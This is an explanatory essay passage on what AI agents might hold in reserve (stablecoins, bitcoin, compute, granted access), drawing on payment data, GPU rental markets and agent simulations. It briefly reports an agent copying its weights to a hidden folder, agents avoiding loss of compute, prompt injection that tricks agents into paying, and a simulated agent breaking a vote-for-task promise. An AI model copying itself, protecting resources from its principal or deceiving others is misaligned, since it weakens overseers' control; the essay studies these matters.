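The looser test counted any wallet that made payments of varying size, averaging less than a dollar, through a facilitator. The stricter one also required the pattern to last for months, and required the wallet either to appear in a public register of agents or to pay more than one seller. The looser test attributed 7.5% of the remaining money to agents, about $1.9 million, and the stricter one attributed 0.6%, about $150,000. Hodge notes that both figures could be too low, because an agent that keeps buying the same service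 at the same price would look like a script.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* by tracing 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base over 280 days. In 21% of these payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% were between linked wallets. They could trace only $187,861 to services they could name, though as much as $20.3 million might have been genuine spending.

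This kind of activity is cheap to create. Ling and colleagues estimate that repeating all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in transaction fees, which the facilitators would pay. Linked wallets don't prove fraud, because a company that manages wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) also points out that the classifications do not establish anyone's intent.

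Hodge's figures are more helpful for showing which money agents use because they include every currency, while Ling and colleagues counted only USDC payments. The x402 system allows other currencies, and Dune's *Agentic payments* lists a euro stablecoin among those that can appear in x402 data. But Hodge's three blockchains do not include bitcoin's own network, and the data also leave out agents' card payments and bank transfers. The 99.6% is therefore USDC's share of x402 payments, and its share of all agents' spending must be lower.

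### Who chose the currency

The models' survey answers differ from what software does partly because the survey covered saving as well as spending, while x402 is a way to pay. Bitcoin's lead in the survey came mainly from the saving scenarios, and stablecoins came first for payments. But the models still chose bitcoin for 36% of payments, and it barely appears in the x402 data.

The survey let models choose any currency and gave them no other traders to consider. In a trade, the buyer has to use a currency that the seller accepts. As in the token model earlier, accepting a currency makes sense only if enough others accept it too.

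People usually chose the currency before the agent made its first purchase. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) notes that USDC is the default in x402's reference workflow, a sample process for developers. Developers typically put USDC in the agent's wallet, and Hodge found that nearly every seller in the x402 catalogue asks for it. Among human buyers, too, the most common reason given for paying in cryptocurrency was that the seller had asked them to, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City report cited in eMarketer's *Four crypto trends from 2025*.

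So the x402 data provide very little evidence of what agents with different goals would choose for themselves, but they do show that a new agent would find USDC already in use. An agent that wanted to buy data or computing through x402 would have a strong reason to get USDC, even if it preferred to save in something else.

The developer can also influence choices that appear to be the agent's own. Wu found a pattern of activity inside the model Gemma 3 27B that responded specifically to bitcoin. The model then divided investments among nine assets for 324 hypothetical investors. Strengthening the pattern raised bitcoin's average share from 8.5% to 13.7%, and suppressing it lowered the share to 3.9%. The prompts were the same each time, so reading them would not have revealed the cause.

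A better experiment would give agents different tasks, real balances, months of uncertain bills and several currencies they could easily exchange. Researchers could then see what the agents kept between payments. Not every wallet should start with USDC, because an agent might leave its balance as it was.

### Risks to an agent's balance

An AI agent also has to consider how it could lose its money or become unable to spend it. Some of these risks are worse for an agent than for other holders.

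A bank can freeze an account, and a court can order it to do so. The agent's principal can also close the account or withdraw the money, since the account is in the principal's name. Stablecoins do not avoid this problem entirely. Circle can block a wallet from moving USDC, and the GENIUS Act, a US law from July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to. TFTC points out that a USDC payment on Base relies on two trusted companies, Circle and Coinbase.

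Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, but anyone with the key to a wallet can take the coins. This is a bigger risk for an AI agent than for a person, who can memorise a key or hide it in a drawer. An agent usually runs on a computer that someone else controls, and that person may be able to copy its files. Holding bitcoin might therefore protect an agent's money from an issuer such as Circle, but probably not from the agent's own principal.

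Thieves may not need the key, because, as Xiang and colleagues note, an attacker can hide instructions in material that an agent reads and trick it into paying. They recommend spending limits that the agent cannot override. If an agent can spend $100 a day and its owner takes three days to notice an attack and cancel the agent's permission to spend, the largest possible loss under their formula is $400. It is not $300 because three days that start partway through one day fall across four calendar days, each with its own $100 limit.

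Such limits make a balance safer but less liquid. With a limit of $100 a day, the furniture seller could have $10,000 in its wallet and still be unable to pay an urgent $3,000 bill. Amazon's cloud business now offers budget and time limits for agents' payments, according to EconoTimes. As such limits become more common, an agent's ability to spend may depend as much on its permissions as on its balance.

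Inflation makes little difference to money an agent plans to spend next month. At 3% a year, $10,000 loses about $25 of purchasing power in a month. Over ten years, its purchasing power would fall to about $7,400 in today's money. An agent with a distant goal therefore has more reason to move its savings out of dollars, unless they earn enough interest to offset inflation.

Price swings can be a much more immediate problem. Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value in 2022. If the furniture seller kept its $3,000 reserve in bitcoin and the price fell by 20%, it would have only $2,400 and could miss a payment. To still have $3,000 after such a fall, it would need to start with $3,750. Stablecoins are much steadier, but they can lose their fixed price. In March 2023, USDC briefly fell below 90 cents after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which held some of its reserves.

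An agent might lend its stablecoins to earn a return, but then it may not be able to get them back when it needs them. Xiang and colleagues report that after thieves attacked the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO in April 2026, borrowers were using nearly all the USDC in one market on Aave, a large online lending system, for four days. Lenders with $1.89 billion in that market could not withdraw. Such a loan may be a good investment in a normal month, but it is a poor reserve if other agents are likely to need their money back at the same time.

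Finally, sellers may refuse the currency. The official catalogue of x402 services had 25,163 listings on Base in June 2026, but Ling and colleagues found that these led to only 811 different recipients, of which just 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Only about half of the web addresses they tested still responded with a request for payment. USDC is more useful than these figures suggest, because an owner with an exchange account can turn it into dollars. An agent that cannot do that has far fewer sellers to choose from, and some firms may refuse to deal with agents in any currency.

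### Keynes's four terms for money

Putting these points into Keynes's sum shows how the three main kinds of money compare as a reserve for bills in dollars.

| Term | Bank deposit | USDC in a wallet | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield from use (q) | Sometimes a little interest | None from the issuer | None |
| Carrying cost (c) | Usually small account fees | Low, apart from the risk of theft | Low, apart from the risk of theft |
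| Liquidity premium (l) | High if the principal gives the agent access | High for x402 services, lower if the agent cannot convert it | Lower, because few bills are in bitcoin |
| Expected price change (a) | Zero in dollars | Zero if the issuer keeps its promise | Very uncertain |

The GENIUS Act forbids stablecoin issuers to pay interest, so USDC yields nothing unless the agent lends it or someone other than the issuer offers a reward. Because the sum is in dollars, inflation appears as a price increase for other assets, such as desks that will cost more next year, and not in the column for bank deposits.

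For an agent with an ordinary principal and bills, a bank deposit is probably the best of the three. USDC is better for very small online payments, or for an agent that can control a wallet but not a bank account. Bitcoin makes most sense for an agent that worries more about an issuer freezing its money than about a sudden fall in price. Some agents could reasonably have that worry, but it is hard to see why agents with almost any goal would share it.

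The liquidity premium also depends on how much money the agent already has. In the furniture seller's case, the first $1,000 of cash prevents an average loss of $750 a month, a premium of 75%. The next $2,000 prevents a further $200, or 10%. The last $7,000 prevents only $50, or about 0.7%. Since stock earns 4% more than cash, the seller should hold only $3,000 in cash. Keynes expected the premium on money to fall slowly, but here it falls quickly because the example includes only one reason to hold money, and large shortfalls are rare.

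These percentages don't depend on the goal of selling furniture. The theorem prover and the reef agent would get the same premiums if they faced the same shortfalls and lost as much by missing a payment. They might still hold different amounts of cash, because the return they give up by holding it depends on what else they could do with the money.

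## Compute: a resource to own or to rent

Compute looks like the best candidate for something that agents with different goals would all want to hold. The furniture seller can still write to its customers after it runs out of cash, as long as somebody is paying for the chips it runs on, but it can't do anything if the chips stop. The same is true of the theorem prover and the reef agent.

### What more compute buys

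An agent with extra compute can run more copies of itself, reason for longer before it acts, or finish the same work sooner by spreading it over more chips. Suppose the theorem prover needs ten chip-hours for each attempt at a lemma, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. With 1,000 chip-hours it can make 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. One chip would take about six weeks to make all 100 attempts, while 100 chips would take ten hours.

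Another 1,000 chip-hours would raise the chance of success to 98%, so the second batch adds far less than the first. In practice even the first batch would probably help less than this, because copies of one model tend to get stuck at the same step.

Compute can also be worth more when others have less of it. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI assistants to negotiate with one another very rapidly for their users, and think those with the most compute and information could get the best deals. How much compute an agent wants might then depend on how much its rivals have, much as one side in a lawsuit may spend more on lawyers because the other side does.

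### Compute as leverage over an agent

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, base a legal proposal on the fact that agents cannot run without compute. Their resource constraint thesis is that any agent with a goal needs resources to reach it, and every AI agent needs compute in particular. Humans need food in a similar way, but eating ten times as much does not let a person think ten times as much, whereas an agent can always use more compute.

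Anyone who can take away an agent's compute can stop it from reaching its goal. A capable agent will notice this and avoid actions that would lead to losing its compute, even if it doesn't fear punishment or care about its own survival. It only has to recognise that its plan will fail if it cannot run.

Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents manage companies that people own, with each company holding the money and compute its agents use. If a company caused harm, a court could take some of its assets. They also expect competition to remove badly run companies, because a company that wastes its money will eventually be unable to pay for compute. They apply the same reasoning to an agent that copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a hidden folder. The copy does nothing until it has chips to run on, and any compute it gets from the company is no longer available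 to the original.

The argument about what agents need is convincing, but how much leverage that need gives others depends on the circumstances. A court that seizes one company's servers has little leverage over an agent that can rent others tomorrow under a different name. The threat of seizure also won't deter an agent that can finish its task before anyone reacts. If the furniture seller's goal is to collect as many deposits as possible by midnight, losing its compute the next morning won't affect that goal.

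Needing compute is also different from storing it. In Arbel and colleagues' account, a failing company loses its compute because it has run out of money. A company with money in the bank would be safe as long as someone would sell it compute.

However, an agent that has stopped running cannot buy more compute, even with $10,000 in its account. It therefore needs either enough prepaid compute to last until its next purchase or a standing instruction to pay the hosting bill automatically. This is a reason to keep hours or days of compute in reserve, but not years.

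### Chips, chip-hours and credits

"Compute" can mean at least three things an agent could pay for: a chip, an hour on a chip, or a promise of future hours. The three differ greatly in liquidity.

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200 and B300. A GPU lasts for years, but it needs a server, electricity and cooling, and it loses value as better chips come out. Companies disagree about how quickly. In January 2025, Amazon cut the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Later that year, the investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years was more realistic. With equal annual write-offs, these periods mean that a chip loses between 18% and 50% of its original value each year.

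The H100 went on sale in 2022, and its rental price was still rising in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). This counts against the most pessimistic estimates, although old chips may be holding their value only because new ones are scarce.

An owner can raise money from chips without selling them, which Tirole calls funding liquidity. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. More recently, filings in China described a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a $14 million loan, according to an item listed with EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026). But lenders usually consider the owner's rental contracts as well as the hardware, so an agent with one chip and no customers could probably borrow much less against it.

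A chip-hour is easy to buy. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises GPUs by the hour with no contract, a one-hour minimum and a setup time of about 90 seconds. Setting up a whole physical server takes one to three days. But nobody can store a chip-hour, so any hour a chip sits idle is lost.

To secure compute hours for later, an agent has to buy a provider's commitment to supply them. In 2025, for example, Amazon's cloud business sold blocks of GPU time up to eight weeks ahead. Customers paid in full when they booked and could not cancel. Other providers sign contracts for one or two years. Some customers can transfer hours they don't need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes startups quietly looking for others to take over their capacity through brokers. The need for brokers suggests that these transfers are slow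 and their prices negotiable.

Prepaid credits with an AI company are usually worse to hold. They typically expire, often after a year, and the customer cannot turn them back into money, so their liquidity premium is close to zero.

The values of different promises of compute can even move in opposite directions. Most AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. An agent that had reserved GPU hours at a fixed price would have gained, while one that had prepaid for a fixed number of tokens would have lost.

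### What happened to rents in 2026

The B200 is a good test of how well an agent could predict the price of compute, because several firms track its rent. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives figures from the data company Silicon Data for immediate rental and longer contracts. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives hourly rents from two other firms, Ornn and SemiAnalysis. The asking price in the last row comes from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about SpaceX's data centres, and covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200.

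| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, immediate rental | May to November 2026 | Up 28% |
| Silicon Data, 12-month contract | May to November 2026 | Up 22% |
| Silicon Data, 24-month contract | May to November 2026 | Up 14% |
| Ornn, hourly rent | Three months to early December | $6.38 to $8.92, up 40% |
| SemiAnalysis, hourly rent | Three months to early December | $5.52 to $6.62, up 20% |
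| SpaceX, asking price | Reported in late November | $15.50 to about $11, down 29% |

Ornn's latest figure is 35% higher than SemiAnalysis's for the same chip, while two government bond dealers' prices would normally differ by a tiny fraction of that. Advertised rents are also well above actual rents. In mid-October, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Part of the difference probably comes from discounts for large or long-term customers, but an owner still cannot expect to get the advertised rate.

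It is less clear whether rents were still rising by December. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, while the index firms told TechCrunch, whose reporting Сизов relays, that they saw no general fall in demand. These accounts could both be true if sellers who hoped for very high rents were disappointed while the typical rent hardly moved. SpaceX had been asking far more than the rents in the indexes, and even its lower price was about 23% above Ornn's figure.

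Earlier swings were larger. Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024) describes how H100 rents fell from about $8 an hour to about $2, partly because companies that had reserved too many hours tried to resell them. An agent that had put its wealth into long H100 contracts at the peak would have lost most of it.

Exchanges are trying to make these risks easier to trade. CME Group, a US futures exchange operator, planned to launch contracts on rental prices for Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs on 5 October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). In August, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) asked for public comments on such products (PYMNTS, 2026, *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts*). CME then missed its launch date because it did not have approval (Campbell, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*).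 By 29 October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The prediction market Kalshi was already offering a similar product in August (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

Even an approved futures contract on compute would work differently from one on wheat. If wheat for delivery next year becomes too expensive compared with wheat today, a trader can buy some now, store it and deliver it later, which pulls the two prices together. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that this does not work for chip-hours because they cannot be stored. An agent can therefore infer much less about next year's rent from today's than it could with wheat prices.

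### Whether compute could become a currency

Some people in the industry already call compute a currency. Pete Keavey, who is in charge of energy and environmental products at CME, said in August that compute had become the currency of the AI era, according to 金融界's *芝商所(CME.US)计划于10月5日推出算力期货 开辟对冲AI风险新途径* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that compute would be the currency of the future. Neither is a neutral observer, because CME would earn fees from trading in compute and OpenAI has to persuade investors to fund enormous amounts of it.

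Keavey also compared compute with oil, which seems closer to the truth. Oil is essential, valuable and heavily traded, but people still price it in dollars, and hardly anyone accepts it in order to buy something else with it. Similarly, each of the planned futures contracts follows an index of one month's rent for one GPU, so it pays out in money rather than time on a chip.

Compute meets some of the conditions that Menger said make a good saleable. Many buyers want it badly and can pay for it, and for most of 2026 demand exceeded supply. Chip-hours are easy to divide, and customers can use them from another continent.

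Compute works poorly as money mainly because it can't be stored. Unlike salt, a chip-hour accepted in the morning can't be spent in the afternoon. The chips themselves last, but they are too large a unit for everyday payments and are expensive to move and run. Different chips also aren't interchangeable, and their rents can move in opposite directions. EconoTimes reported that in the week to 28 November, the implied rent on a B200 rose by 4.7% to $9.52, while the rent on a B300 fell by 5.7% to $10.85.

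US rules also limit who can buy or rent advanced chips, and new curbs in November stopped some data centres from serving Chinese customers. Finn Puklowski, who runs a small cloud company, estimated that the curbs might free about a gigawatt of computing capacity for other customers, according to Сизов. A change in the law can therefore alter both who may hold compute and what it is worth.

A better candidate for a currency would be a transferable credit from a trusted cloud company, good for an hour on a standard chip at any time in the next year. This would resemble the baker's note in Innes's argument, with chip time in place of bread. AI agents would have a better reason than people to accept it, since all of them need compute. An agent that couldn't use the credit that week could expect to find another agent that needed it.

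But the credit would share a weakness with the prisoners' cigarettes. When compute became scarce, holders would use their credits for computing instead of spending them, just when others most needed something to trade with. Prices in chip-hours would also change whenever rents did. If a sofa cost 100 chip-hours in May and its dollar price stayed the same, it would have cost about 78 in November. A business that had promised in May to pay its suppliers in chip-hours would have owed them 28% more in dollars by November.

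An agent could avoid the second problem if its income and bills were both in chip-hours. But most agents deal with people and firms that already accept dollars. The language models in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's survey sometimes stated prices in units of compute but never chose to save in those units.

### Renting, reserving or buying 1,000 hours

Suppose an agent expects to need 1,000 hours on a B200 chip six months from now, and the rent today is $9 an hour. It could keep $9,000 and rent a chip when it needs one. It could sign a forward contract that fixes the price of those hours at $9 each. Or it could buy a chip now.

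中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that cloud companies recover the cost of a chip in about nine months. Nine months of continuous rental at $8.92 an hour comes to about $59,000, so this example assumes that the chip costs $60,000, including its share of a server. Running it costs $2 an hour. After the job, the agent sells it for $45,000 if rents have not changed, half that if they have halved, and twice that if they have doubled. An agent with customers could also rent the chip out for 3,000 hours before the job, at $9 an hour, and earn $21,000 after running costs.

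| Plan | Rent halves | Rent stays level | Rent doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep money and rent later | $4,500 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| Sign a forward contract | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Buy a chip and leave it idle until the job | $39,500 | $17,000 | Gain of $28,000 |
| Buy a chip and rent it out until the job | $18,500 | Gain of $4,000 | Gain of $49,000 |

Buying a chip only for this job is a poor plan unless rents rise sharply. An owner that can also find customers may do very well, but mostly from renting out the chip. That owner has bet $60,000 on rents to meet a $9,000 need. If it had only $10,000 of its own and borrowed the rest, and rents then halved, it would have $41,500 to repay a $50,000 loan, before interest.

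The choice between money and the forward contract is closer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rent halves, a 40% chance that it stays level and a 20% chance that it doubles. The average rent is then $9 an hour, so both plans cost $9,000 on average. If the agent is certain to need the hours, the forward contract is safer, because if it holds money and the rent doubles, its $9,000 buys only 500 hours.

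Money becomes more attractive when the agent is unsure it will need the hours. If the need disappears, the agent loses nothing by having kept its money, but if it has signed the contract, it must find a buyer for 1,000 hours. If it sells them for 20% less than the going rent, which is close to the gap between advertised and actual H100 rates, it would lose $1,800 on average.

Now suppose compute may be scarce. If the agent needs the hours and has not reserved them, there is a 10% chance that it cannot get them at all, and the delay would cost it $20,000. The contract therefore saves the agent an average of $2,000 if it needs the hours and loses it an average of $1,800 if it doesn't, so the agent should sign if it thinks the chance of needing them is above 47%. If the contract forbids resale, the agent loses the full $9,000 if it doesn't need the hours, and should sign only if the chance is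 above 82%.

When compute is scarce, it is rational for an agent to hold it directly if the agent might not be able to buy or rent it in time and going without would seriously set back its goals. The case is stronger if the agent tends to need compute when everyone else does. For example, if a new technique makes longer reasoning much more useful, thousands of agents could try to rent extra chips in the same week.

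### Why technology firms make long commitments

Large technology firms seem to be committing to compute in advance rather than keeping their money and renting when they need to. They are building data centres at enormous cost and signing leases of up to 30 years. In a December 2025 filing, Oracle alone reported $248 billion of future lease commitments, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. If these well-informed buyers prefer to commit early, an AI agent may have reason to do the same.

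Whether an agent can rely on renting compute depends partly on how much it needs. An agent can rent one more GPU in 90 seconds, but no market could supply a million more by next week. Data centres and their power connections take years to build, and someone has to commit to them before work begins. In Menger's terms, money is highly saleable (easy to exchange) for small amounts of compute and much less so for very large ones.

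These firms are also unusually sure that they will use what they build. A cloud company serves thousands of customers, so if the theorem prover needs fewer hours next month, a drug developer may need more. Similarly, the versatile input in the earlier worked example was worth buying early because the agent had a 95% chance of needing it. Many of these firms also sell compute, so their data centres are more like a furniture seller's stock than its savings.

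A 30-year lease mostly secures a building and electricity, and the tenant will probably replace the chips inside several times. Some firms have also paid for the option to leave early. When Meta arranged the financing of its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana in 2025, it took an initial lease of only four years, with options to extend. In return, it promised investors a limited payment if it left early and the site had lost too much value.

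The commitments may also prove too large. 中财网 reports a concern that chip supplies could outgrow data centres' capacity to install them. It also reports that Nvidia has offered guarantees of up to $118 billion to support its cloud customers, so Nvidia bears some of its buyers' risk.

None of this gives an agent with $10,000 much reason to own a chip. But an agent that managed work for millions of users would be much more like Oracle, because it would steadily need compute that it could not get at short notice. So as agents get larger, they might shift from holding money towards controlling compute directly, even if their goals stay the same.

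### Keynes's four terms for compute

An hour of chip time cannot be held, so the sum applies only to chips and to promises of future time.

| Term | Owned chip | Reserved hours | Prepaid credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield from use (q) | High while it runs | None until the date, then high | None until used |
| Carrying cost (c) | Electricity, cooling and hosting | None before the date, but unused hours are lost | None before expiry, then total |
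| Liquidity premium (l) | Low, though a lender may accept it as security | Low, and zero if resale is forbidden | About zero |
| Expected price change (a) | Usually falls with age, but can rise in a shortage | Follows rents, which are hard to predict | No gain the holder can collect |

Unlike the delivery van, compute has a positive yield from use for every AI agent. The theorem prover has nothing to deliver, but it needs compute to run. Agents with different goals would therefore agree about compute more than about most useful things, because it is versatile rather than because it is liquid.

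An agent that sells furniture and an agent that proves theorems would agree mainly on the value of the first few hours of chip time. The furniture seller needs enough compute to answer customers and plan its orders, and more reasoning beyond that would add few sales. The theorem prover could use 1,000 hours on a single lemma and still have thousands of other problems to try. If each had $10,000 to hold until next month, the furniture seller would have little reason to reserve chip time, while the theorem prover might reasonably spend most of its money on it.

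## Access: permissions and positions that others grant

Access is a permission or position that someone else grants and can usually take back. The theorem prover can rent 1,000 hours of chip time only if a cloud company accepts it, or its department, as a customer. The furniture seller needs a marketplace to list its desks, and the reef agent needs permission to download sonar images. In a larger firm, an agent might also have the right to take on certain jobs, or to decide which other agents get them.

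### A right to a thing and the ability to benefit from it

*A Theory of Access* (Ribot and Peluso, 2003) defines access as the ability to benefit from things, and property as the right to benefit from them. The paper is about natural resources, where people often have one without the other. A family may own a stand of timber, for example, but have no road to take it to a buyer. AI agents tend to have access without property. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, has no right to any of the stock but decides what to do with it.

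Ribot and Peluso's definition of access is too broad for comparing access with money or compute. According to *Access revisited* (Hansen, Myers and Chhotray, 2020), their list of ways to benefit from a resource includes capital and technology, along with markets, knowledge, authority and social identity. Money would then be one more kind of access. The word is more useful here if it covers only things that another party must agree to.

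A permission can also contain several different rights. EnvJustice's *access and use rights* (2013) describes how the political scientists Elinor Ostrom and Edella Schlager classify them. A withdrawal right lets its holder take something out of a resource, as when the reef agent downloads images. Someone with a management right decides how and when others may do this, and someone with an exclusion right decides who may do it. A transfer right lets its holder pass any of these rights to someone else.

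People with the later rights usually have the earlier ones too. A position can be very powerful but completely illiquid, because power over others depends mostly on the right to exclude, while liquidity depends on the right to transfer. The moderator of an online forum, for example, can ban members but can't sell the job.

### Why access is hard to sell

Most grantors choose whom to let in. A bank checks each customer, and a hospital lets a particular researcher see its records because it trusts that researcher to keep them private. These checks would be pointless if the recipient could sell the permission to a stranger, so contracts often forbid resale. Many organisations also give software only the permissions it needs for its current task, and only until the task ends, which makes it hard for an agent to build up a reserve of access.

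Even without a ban, the risk of losing access can make that access almost unsaleable. Suppose the furniture seller's place on a marketplace earns it $1,000 a month, and there is a 5% chance each month that the marketplace will withdraw it. The seller would keep its place for 20 months on average, so the place is worth about $20,000. If another agent took over the account, the marketplace might notice the change, and the monthly chance of losing the place could rise to 50%. The buyer would then keep the place for only two months on average, so it would offer at most $2,000, a tenth of what the place is worth to the furniture seller.

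Access can be fairly liquid if the grantor allows transfers, but it loses value when others can get the same thing without permission. New York's taxi medallions, which are permits to pick up passengers on the street, sold for more than $1 million each at their peak around 2014, and lenders accepted them as security. They lost most of their value within a few years, after ride-hailing apps gave other drivers a way to reach the same passengers.

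### Six agents and three tasks a day

In *AI Agent Economics*, Lingyun Zhang and Shang Shang tested how language-model agents behave when they need permission to work. They ran 24 simulated worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. Each world had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days.

Every agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day and another 0.08 each time it called the model, and it dropped out when it had none left. An agent that never found work would therefore last less than 13 days. There were three cybersecurity puzzles each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, awarded only if an automatic checker accepted the answer. Agents could talk publicly or privately, give energy to one another, vote and run for office. Zhang and Shang did not tell them how to use these options.

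The main comparison was between six worlds in which the election winner decided who got the day's puzzles and six in which the agents held the same elections but the software assigned the puzzles at random. In the remaining 12 worlds, the winner also assigned the puzzles, but one other thing was changed. Four left out the instruction to survive, four replaced political words with neutral symbols, and four removed the effect of running out of energy, though agents could still see and transfer it.

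| Version | Worlds | Energy transfers | Promises of tasks | Votes exchanged for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner assigns tasks | 6 | 52 | 10 | 3 |
| Winner has no power | 6 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral words | 4 | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Symbolic energy | 4 | 1 | 36 | 5 |

Inequality was greater when the winner had real power. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for tasks and one for energy. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything. Real power raised the average by 0.085 (0.122 with GPT and 0.047 with DeepSeek), and nearly all of the increase came from energy. Winners also gave themselves work more often than the random draw gave it to them.

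The random draw was worse in other respects. It left more days with no work assigned, and the longest an agent went without a task averaged 5.7 days, compared with 4.2 when the winner chose. So an agent with the power to assign work made the group less equal but wasted fewer opportunities.

A promise of future access is a poor thing to accept in a trade if nobody can enforce it. Candidates with real power to offer made such promises and did not always keep them. One agent promised another agent one of the three tasks in return for its vote, won, gave all three to others, and later admitted that it had broken its promise. Winners kept four of the ten promises made in the first six worlds, though in some of the other cases the candidate lost or a condition was not met.

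The symbolic worlds, where energy didn't matter, are the most relevant to what agents would hold. Agents there made only one energy transfer, compared with 41 in the four matching worlds where energy mattered, although no agent dropped out and all of them could still transfer energy. They still competed for tasks, with 89 contested elections and more promises than in all the other worlds combined.

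This tells us little about whether agents that want access only as a means would care more about it than about a money-like balance. The only reward for tasks in these worlds was energy, which no longer did anything, so the agents can't have wanted the tasks for what they led to. They may have treated solving puzzles as the purpose of the exercise, either because of how the world was described to them or because their developers had trained them to complete tasks. Access to work would then be close to a final goal for them.

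Neither model family replaced transfers with promises, although the combined totals seem to show that. Of the 40 transfers that disappeared, 39 were in the two GPT worlds, and the DeepSeek agents had made hardly any to begin with. The whole increase in promises came from the two DeepSeek worlds. Survival probably explains part of that increase, since agents that last all 25 days have more elections in which to make promises.

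The finding that agents without work made no transfers rests on an even smaller sample, a single world that Zhang and Shang ran separately from the 24. Its six agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders, but gave one another no energy. They stopped because they reached a limit on model calls, and they still had energy left. Zhang and Shang take this to mean that the agents could have made transfers and didn't. But extra energy would not have kept any of them running longer, so they seem to have had little reason to transfer it.

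The result about real power is stronger because Zhang and Shang set their test in advance. Ten of the 400 ways to relabel the 12 worlds within the two families would have given a difference at least as large, a probability of 2.5%, which is exactly the limit they had set. But the result still rests on three worlds for each combination of model and office. The agents in those 12 worlds solved only 62 puzzles in total, fewer than one each, and lasted 11 days on average. They also all had the same tasks and needs, so the experiment can't show whether agents with different goals would want the same access.

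### Where money does not buy access

Outside simulations, some sellers and banks turn agents away even when the person they act for has plenty of money. Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can shop and book travel, on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it from shopping on its site less than two weeks later. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who will control the relationship with customers.

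Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an AI agent. Meta replied that Muse could not see users' passwords or payment details and that users had to approve every purchase. But *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) points out that these safeguards are inside Muse, where Amazon can't check them. A stablecoin payment would not help, because it proves only that someone has paid, not that the right person agreed to the payment.

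In March 2026, a US district court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from helping people shop on Amazon. The judge reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. The appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. It held that Amazon would probably lose its computer-access claims because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that decision in place on 10 September.

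Amazon blocked Muse days later. A ruling that an agent's visit is probably not a computer-access offence doesn't oblige a shop to serve the agent, so the agent may still be unable to buy anything there. The ruling may also offer less protection to more independent agents. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges as noting that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from its user. An agent that pursued a goal of its own would not fit that description.

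Banks have been stricter. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) adds that JPMorgan still lets customers share their data through approved services. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar restrictions at other large banks. According to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (Cailian Press, 2026), Citi also bars third-party agents from logging in, and the head of Bank of America wants a person to take part in authorising payments.

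Some firms offer agents part of the access they might want. The brokerage Charles Schwab plans a channel that would let outside models read balances and investment research but not move money, so an agent would gain information about the money without control over it. Scalable Capital, a German bank, has let customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to place trades since August, if the customer approves each one. The assistants can't make payments or withdrawals.

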